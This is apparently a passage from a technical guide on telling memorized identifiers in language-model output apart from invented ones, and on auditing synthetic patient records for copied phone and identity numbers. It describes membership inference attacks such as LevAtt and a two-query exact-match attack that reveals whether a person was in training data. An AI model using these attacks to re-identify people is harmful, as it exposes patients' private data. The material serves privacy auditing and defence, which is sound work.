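Rephrasing the prompt can also stop a model from producing a number it has memorized. After Nazare and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish, GPT-J gave almost none of the phone numbers it had previously recalled correctly. A test that required the same number in both languages would have mislabeled the rest as invented.

The evaluator should measure agreement among samples separately for each prompt wording, because a number that appears after every wording may be one the model produces by default. A number may well be recalled if it appears only after one exact passage, and far more often there than other numbers in the same format.

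### Signals for known and unknown names

An evaluator who has the model's weights can also look at its internal activity, a list of values it computes for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a language.

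Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Gemma 2 that separate known names from unknown ones. They asked the model about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

These features also influence the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially increased the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma chat model refused nearly every question. Increasing the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

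Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features lead the model to decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can produce a wrong answer when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

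Neither study tested identifiers, but the error in the Karpathy example could also occur with them. A model may know a large pharmacy chain well without having learned the phone number of any branch. The chain's name would activate the known-name features, and the model might then invent a number. An evaluator who treated those features as a sign of recall would mistake the invented number for a memorized one.

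### Probes for memorized text

An evaluator can test for memorization more directly by training a probe, a linear classifier that distinguishes the model's internal activity on memorized text from its activity on non-memorized text. A probe trained on only one memorized string can succeed by recognizing that string's words. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, therefore trained their probe on several memorized passages, such as the opening of a software licence, and tested it on another that was not in the training set.

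Depending on the model, the probe was 19 to 35 percentage points more accurate on the new memorized passages than a control probe was at telling two non-memorized paraphrases apart. But the gap was still 19 points for a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which had memorized nothing, compared with 32 for the trained version. Much of the signal can therefore come from the texts themselves.

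The probe's signal is also separate from the model's ability to recite. When Rupa and Andy removed the signal from one layer, the gap at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model still recited the passages. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.78 to 0.93 for a probe that distinguishes memorized sequences from others, and warns that a stable probe does not prove that the model stores a memory in that form.

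Rupa and Andy tested prose passages, which give a probe far more information than nine digits do. To use the method on phone numbers, an evaluator would need numbers known to be memorized and would have to compare each with invented numbers on the same page.

### Separating memorization from skill in the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a way to edit memorization out of a model. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's errors increase when its weights change in a given direction. Directions with high average curvature support skills used across many texts. Low-curvature directions mostly support recitation, and removing them from the weights greatly reduced it while leaving the model coherent.

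In principle, an evaluator could make this edit and check whether a disputed phone number disappears. But the edit also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts without a source text, so an invented number might also change because the edited model handles digits differently. The evaluator would need to measure how often clearly invented numbers survive the edit.

### What a fall in log-probability proves

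Some researchers try to remove personal information by finding a feature that seems to represent it and suppressing that feature. If the log-probability of the identifier falls, they take this as evidence that the feature stored the identifier. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) showed that this inference is often wrong.

They fine-tuned three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on made-up medical notes, each ending with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. For each kind of detail, at three depths in each model, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct string. They then compared suppressing that feature with a control that changed the model's internal activity by the same amount in a random direction.

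Of the 36 cases, 17 looked successful on log-probability alone. Only one, for names in Llama 3.1 8B, also made the string's tokens fall clearly in the model's ranking and had at least five times the effect of the random change on both measures. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the random change did more than the chosen feature:

| Detail | Change in log-probability, chosen feature | Change in log-probability, random direction |
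|---|---|---|
| Name | −2.8 | −7.5 |
| Patient number | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Phone number | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Email address | −0.3 | −3.6 |

Any large enough intervention can make a model worse at predicting an exact string. In the one successful case, scores on three general knowledge and medical tests changed by at most one point. In two of the failed cases, the scores fell by 12 to 34 points, so the intervention had damaged much more than the model's handling of names.

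In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found what they call a clear memorization signal for email addresses, but mostly found none for phone numbers or patient numbers. By their description, the fine-tuning notes and the test records shared no names, numbers or addresses, so the models could not have learned the test identifiers from those notes. The email addresses were built from the patients' names and a few common domains, so the signal may come from the models reconstructing the addresses rather than recalling them.

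This does not weaken the main result. The log-probabilities fell even though fine-tuning had not taught the models these strings, so a fall alone can't prove that a model had memorized a string.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An evaluator can ask a model how confident it is in a business's phone number, or show it the number and measure the probability it assigns to "true". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses the second method, known as p(True), as a baseline. At best, such a score shows whether the number is right for that business, not whether the model recalled it.

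Leading models still guess often enough that an answer alone is not evidence that the model memorized it. In Churilov's test, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named by each of the five models did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages, even though it also declined or returned no usable code most often, for 31.5% of the prompts.

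A warning in a model's output can be right but give the wrong reason. In Irregular's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's output included a warning not to use the password it had generated, on the grounds that the password had been "processed through servers". The real weakness was that the password was predictable.

Stated confidence is worth recording only if the evaluator also asks the model about businesses that do not exist. If the model reports as much confidence in a made-up pharmacy's number as in a real one's, its stated confidence does not help distinguish memorized numbers from invented ones.

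## Auditing synthetic records that contain identifiers

A hospital that wants to share patient records can fine-tune a language model on them, or put some of them in a prompt, and have the model write artificial ones. If the real records contain phone or identity numbers, the synthetic ones will too, and someone has to check before publication whether the model copied any. This auditor can look up every number in the real records, which outsiders can't do with the training data of Gemini or ChatGPT. But a match may be a coincidence, and a number missing from the records may belong to a real person who isn't in them.

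### The usual measures

The standard measures compare whole records. The simplest is the exact match share:

exact match share = synthetic records identical to a training record / all synthetic records

The distance to the closest record (DCR) also catches near-copies. For a synthetic record *s* and a training table *T*, it is the smallest distance to any training record *t*:

DCR(s, T) = min d(s, t), over all t in T

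The distance *d* between two records is the sum of the differences between their corresponding fields. For a quantity such as age, the difference is usually the gap between the two values. For a category such as town, it is 0 if the values are the same and 1 if they differ.

A distance is hard to interpret by itself, because some tables contain many similar people. Auditors therefore keep some real records out of training for comparison. In one common test, a synthetic dataset passes if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training records is at least as large as the 5th percentile for the held-out records. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes another test, which counts how many synthetic records are closer to a training record than to any record in an equally large held-out set. A share near 50% suggests that the synthetic records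 are no closer to the training records than to the held-out ones.

In the made-up example below, *d* is the number of fields that differ. The phone numbers come from the range Britain reserves for fiction, and the table shows only their last three digits.

| Record | Age | Town | Phone | Distance to closest training record | Distance to closest held-out record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 34 | Leeds | 123 | | |
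| Training B | 71 | York | 456 | | |
| Held-out C | 34 | Leeds | 789 | 1 | |
| Held-out D | 52 | Hull | 222 | 3 | |
| Synthetic 1 | 34 | York | 456 | 1 | 2 |
| Synthetic 2 | 52 | Hull | 123 | 2 | 1 |
| Synthetic 3 | 71 | York | 789 | 1 | 2 |
| Synthetic 4 | 52 | Hull | 124 | 3 | 1 |

No synthetic record is identical to a training record. The smallest distance to the training records, used in place of the 5th percentile because the table is so small, is 1 for both the synthetic and the held-out records. Two of the four synthetic records (50%) are closer to the training data. The dataset passes all three tests, although half of its records contain a training patient's phone number.

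Looking up only the phone column reveals the problem. Two of the four numbers belong to training patients, and one belongs to C, whose record was not in the training data.

### Datasets that pass and still leak

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found similar failures on real tables. They generated more than 10,000 datasets from three public tables with three older kinds of generator, none of them a language model. In seven of the nine combinations of table and generator, every dataset passed the exact match test, the distance test and a related test based on the two nearest records. They then ran a membership inference attack that used 1,000 reference models for each record. In one combination, the attack on 1,000 records reached an AUROC of at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200.

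The most exposed record in the study shows why distance missed the leak. It belonged to the only person in a sample of US census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained with that person's record produced the value in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value in a synthetic dataset would know the person was in the training data. But native country was only one of 15 fields, and the synthetic records that contained the value were not the closest ones to the person's real record.

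In a column of identity numbers, every value is as distinctive as "Holland-Netherlands" was in that table.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, show that a publisher could release the held-out records and pass every test, because the tests use those records' distance from the training records as the standard. They also show that the tests can leak information. Some companies let customers edit a synthetic dataset and rerun the exact match test. A customer who adds one person's record and sees the share of matches change learns that the person was in the training data. This attack takes two queries and worked every time, but it requires access to the scores, so it doesn't threaten a hospital that publishes one dataset and nothing else.

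Deleting synthetic records that match real ones can also expose people, because the missing values can reveal the real ones. Suppose the table keeps only the last four digits of each number, and the hospital publishes 100,000 records. If the model picks digits evenly, each of the 10,000 possible endings should appear about ten times, and the chance that a given ending never appears is about 1 in 22,000. If several hundred endings are missing, nearly all of them belong to patients. With full nine-digit numbers, a deleted number would not stand out, because hundreds of millions of others would also be missing.

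*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to defending distance measures. Several of its authors work at Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data and, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro's survey of the industry, uses such a measure. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues deliberately leaked known proportions of real records into synthetic tables, and also tested generators that had learned their training data too closely. Most of the measures rose in line with the inserted risk.

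The two sides mostly tested different leaks. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues mainly tested copies of whole records, which distance measures are designed to find, and Yao and colleagues accept that these measures catch the most severe copying. For subtler leaks, the evidence is mixed but mostly unfavourable to distance measures. In *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), the dataset with the most worrying distance score was also the easiest to attack. But the Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* reports that attack success changed considerably with model size and other settings while DCR stayed largely flat. A failed distance test is therefore a good reason to stop a release, but a pass is almost no help in judging whether the model copied an identifier.

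### Separating copied numbers from coincidences

An exact lookup of the identifier column avoids the weakness of distance measures, but it counts coincidental matches as leaks. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, use held-out people to measure these coincidences. They split a real dataset at random into two halves, generate synthetic text from one half and search the text for identifiers that belong to exactly one person in either half. They call a match with a held-out person a phantom disclosure, because the generator never received that person's record.

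If the generator learned nothing from the training half, each matched identifier is equally likely to come from either half. With *m* matches, all belonging to different people, their test finds evidence of learning at the 5% level if the number of training matches reaches:

m/2 + √(m × ln 20 / 2)

The researchers generated text with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that they fine-tuned with and without differential privacy. They also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the training records with instructions to leave out personal information. The thresholds in the table come from the formula. The study's own thresholds are slightly higher because one person can have several identifiers.

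| Dataset and method | Training matches | Held-out matches | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, fine-tuned | 492 | 271 | 415 |
| Finance, fine-tuned with differential privacy | 15 | 11 | 19 |
| Finance, rewritten | 17 | 14 | 22 |
| Postings, rewritten | 116 | 5 | 74 |

The Postings result shows that telling a model to remove identifiers does not reliably work. In the fine-tuned Finance data, Amin and colleagues count the 271 held-out matches as phantoms, which is 36% of all matches. But the training matches must include coincidences too. If the training and held-out halves are about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 training matches are coincidental, and the model copied about 221. By that estimate, 71% of all matches were coincidences.

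The comparison can't show which 221 the model copied. Running it separately for each kind of identifier would be more informative, because Amin and colleagues' detector covers names as well as account numbers, and names match by chance far more easily. A held-out match can also be recall, because the datasets in the study are public and Gemma or Gemini may have learned some of the held-out records in its original training. Such a match still matters to the person whose number appears, but the hospital's own use of the data did not cause it.

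### LevAtt

Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, argue that ordinary distance is the wrong measure for language models because they write numbers as strings of digits. The values 1,204 and 12,045 are far apart as quantities, but a model that has memorized one can produce the other by adding a digit. Their attack, LevAtt, uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It writes each record as one string and scores a real record *x* by its closest match in the synthetic data *S*:

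score(x) = − min Lev(x, s), over all s in S

A higher score suggests that *x* was among the records the model used. The attacker needs only the published synthetic data and the record in question.

The researchers tested two ways of generating tables. In the first, they put 32, 64 or 128 real rows in the prompt and had the model write the same number of new ones. They did this with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and TabPFN-v2, a smaller model built for tables. They planned 315 runs per model, using 35 public datasets with three random draws at each prompt size. In the second, they fine-tuned models on five larger tables. One system, RealTabFormer, is based on GPT-2 and has a safeguard that checks distances to the training records. The researchers also tried newer language models in RealTabFormer and tested generators that are not language models, such as CTGAN.

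| Model | Source of the real rows | Average AUROC | Members found at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 0.63 | 28% |
| TabPFN-v2 | Prompt | 0.58 | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompt | 0.54 | 13% |
| RealTabFormer with GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | 0.53 | 11% |
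| CTGAN | Training | 0.49 | 9% |

Most of these averages are close to chance, but they include some severe failures. With 128 rows of baseball statistics in TabPFN-v2's prompt, LevAtt used the model's output to separate those rows from held-out ones without error. Attacks based on ordinary distance missed the leak. Among the fine-tuned systems, RealTabFormer leaked the most, despite its distance safeguard.

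Ward and colleagues also report each model's 20 worst runs, which averaged an AUROC of 0.97 for both Llama 3.3 70B and TabPFN-v2. Because they picked these runs by their results, the figure shows how bad a leak can get but not how often it happens. GPT-4o mini's worst runs averaged only 0.60, which could occur by chance in tests with as few as 32 members. They conclude that leakage grows with model size, but three models of different designs, two of them of undisclosed size, are weak evidence for that.

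The study also tests two defences. The first, Digit Modifier, changes some digits after the model has generated the table. The second, the Tendency-based Logit Processor, adjusts the model's raw scores for possible next tokens during generation. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, raises them to the power 1/*t* and scales them back. Higher values of *t* narrow the gaps between the scores, so the model departs more often from a digit sequence it has memorized.

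Digit Modifier distorted the data badly. The second defence barely changed a standard measure of statistical similarity and cut LevAtt's AUROC from as high as 0.79 to 0.55. However, the researchers raised *t* until LevAtt fell below a set threshold. This guaranteed that LevAtt would fail against the finished data, but a different attack might still work.

Both defences protect identity numbers poorly. A changed digit can turn one person's number into another's. The study's appendix also describes a version of Digit Modifier that always adds one to the digits it changes, with 9 becoming 0. Anyone who knows this rule can narrow a nine-digit number down to 512 possible originals, because each digit is either unchanged or raised by one. If one of the nine is a check digit, about 51 remain.

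### From measurements to identity numbers

The tables in Ward and colleagues' study hold measurements such as house prices and chemical properties, not identity numbers. Some of the findings should carry over to identity numbers, because a language model writes both as strings of digits. In simulated tables, LevAtt worked better as the number of digits per row increased, up to about 100. It also worked better when RealTabFormer generated more rows. The AUROC rose by up to 0.2 when the output grew from one to ten times the size of the training table. A table with card and phone numbers has many digits per row, and publishing more of its synthetic version gives the model more chances to repeat a number it has memorized.

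The closeness score does not transfer as well to identifiers. Two identity numbers that differ by one digit belong to different people, whereas a one-digit difference in blood pressure may still describe similar patients. Numeric distance is even less useful because it scores consecutive identity numbers as nearly identical, although their holders may have nothing in common.

Near misses between short numbers are also common by chance. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients with random nine-digit numbers, and a model invents 100,000 more. The formula for coincidental matches gives one expected exact match. Each number has 81 others that differ from it in exactly one digit, so about 81 one-digit near misses are expected. Almost every patient will have a synthetic number that differs from theirs in three digits or fewer. An auditor who wants to treat near misses as damaged copies therefore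 has to compare their count with the count for held-out patients.

Searching the hospital's table also can't detect harm to people who aren't in it. If the model picks 100,000 valid-looking Social Security numbers uniformly at random, about 60,000 will be assigned to real people, but the audit will find only about one match among the 10,000 patients. The other assigned numbers are real only by chance, but a researcher or debt collector who receives the file can't tell that from the numbers.

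### Canaries in published text

A hospital could also plant random canaries in the training data, but the canary design that works best for testing a model can fail when outsiders see only the model's synthetic text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews and on news articles and had it generate new ones. They planted canaries with a high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 250 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 250 equally likely tokens.

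An attacker with access to the model's probabilities could identify these canaries almost perfectly after 12 repetitions. Another attacker, who had only the synthetic text, counted the word pairs in it and used those counts to estimate how likely each canary was. The attacker then compared that estimate with estimates made the same way from reference models' text.

| Canary | Attack on the model, AUROC | Attack on the synthetic text, AUROC |
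|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, surprising text | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Film reviews, ordinary review | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| News, surprising text | 0.996 | 0.654 |
| News, ordinary article | 0.993 | 0.676 |

As the canaries became more surprising, the attack on the model improved, but the attack on the synthetic text fell to chance. The model had memorized the surprising canaries, but a prompt for a film review did not lead it to write anything similar. A canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

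The researchers therefore designed canaries that begin like an ordinary review or article and end with surprising text. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to start generating similar text, and the surprising ending is easier to memorize. With 16 copies of each canary and the overall perplexity held at 31, the best mixed design had an AUROC of 0.760 for film reviews, against 0.741 for entirely ordinary text and 0.673 for canaries without an ordinary opening. For news the figures were 0.716, 0.676 and 0.692. The gain disappears at a false positive rate of 1%, where one of the unmixed designs had a higher true positive rate in both datasets.

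A made-up patient record with a random identity number already combines ordinary text with unpredictable digits. But counting pairs of digits would not detect it, because there are only 100 possible pairs and all of them are common in any table of numbers. The auditor should search the synthetic records for the complete planted number and, for comparison, for a set of numbers drawn the same way but never planted.

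Finding no planted number in the synthetic data is only limited evidence of safety, because the model may have memorized a number it happened not to write. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* proposes fine-tuning a second model on the synthetic data and testing that model for the original canaries. This can detect faint traces that a search would miss. But for a hospital concerned only about identity numbers, a trace too faint to reveal the number matters much less than a full copy.

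### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two tables *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of outputs *O*:

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual way to train a language model under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

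For an identifier, *O* can be all the releases that contain a particular patient's number. Suppose a model that never saw the patient's record would still include the number by accident in 1 release out of 10,000, as it would if each release had 100,000 random nine-digit numbers. Ignoring δ, the guarantee then allows the following chance when the record is in the training data:

| ε | Highest chance that the number appears |
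|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 | Practically no limit |

Amin and colleagues used an ε of 10, so the formal guarantee offered almost no protection for any single number. The protection was much better in practice, as matches on the Finance data fell from 763 to 26, and those 26 were split almost evenly between training and held-out people. Ward and colleagues found that LevAtt failed against a system with differential privacy at every ε they tried, but a classifier trained on that system's synthetic tables did no better than guessing.

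The guarantee usually covers a single record rather than a person. If a patient's number appears in 20 visit records, an ε of 1 for each record becomes an ε of 20 for the number. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's visits as one record in training. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model learned before the hospital fine-tuned it. DP-SGD can't protect rows that someone puts in a prompt either, because the model isn't being trained on them.

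Publishing similarity scores with the data can undo the privacy protection, because the scores are computed from the real records without added noise (Ganev and De Cristofaro).

Even with perfect differential privacy, a model can invent a number that belongs to a real person. The guarantee limits how much the model's output can depend on any one record in the table, so it does not cover people who have no record there.

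### Replacing the identifier column

Few researchers need real identity numbers, so the hospital can replace that column before giving the data to the model. The model then can't copy real numbers from the column, so the hospital doesn't need to estimate how likely copying is. If the replacements come from a reserved range, and software rather than the model fills in the column in the published table, the published numbers can't belong to outsiders either.

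Reserved ranges are often too small. Britain's range for fictional mobile numbers has 1,000 entries, so a table of 50,000 patients would use each about 50 times, and nobody could use the number to link one patient's records. For Social Security numbers, the hospital could use the million strings that begin with 000, which the Social Security Administration never issues, but software that checks the format will reject them. Numbers beginning with 9 are less safe, because the IRS issues nine-digit taxpayer numbers that also start with 9.

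If the file doesn't need realistic numbers, a made-up patient code such as P000123 is simpler. A plain hash of the real number is not safe, because there are only about 889 million possible Social Security numbers, and anyone can hash all of them and look for matches in the file.

Replacing a column of identifiers leaves any that appear elsewhere, such as a phone number a nurse typed into the notes. Even after all identifiers are removed, other facts can single someone out. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on artificial patient records that included Social Security numbers. They planted 100 extra records, each with an invented drug name that appeared nowhere else. They also trained models on records in which a filter had replaced names, phone numbers and other identifiers with placeholders. These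 models memorized the drug names about as well as models trained on the unfiltered records. The filter was not meant to remove drug names, so this result doesn't show that it failed to protect the identifiers.

Differential privacy protected the drug names much better, but the models learned less about the medical records. Having GPT-5.5 rewrite each record and replace any rare detail with a plausible fictional one also protected the names well, even when a planted record appeared 64 times, and the models learned more than with differential privacy. However, the instructions asked for realistic values instead of placeholders, so an invented phone number may belong to a real person. A hospital that uses this method should still fill in the identifiers from a reserved range.
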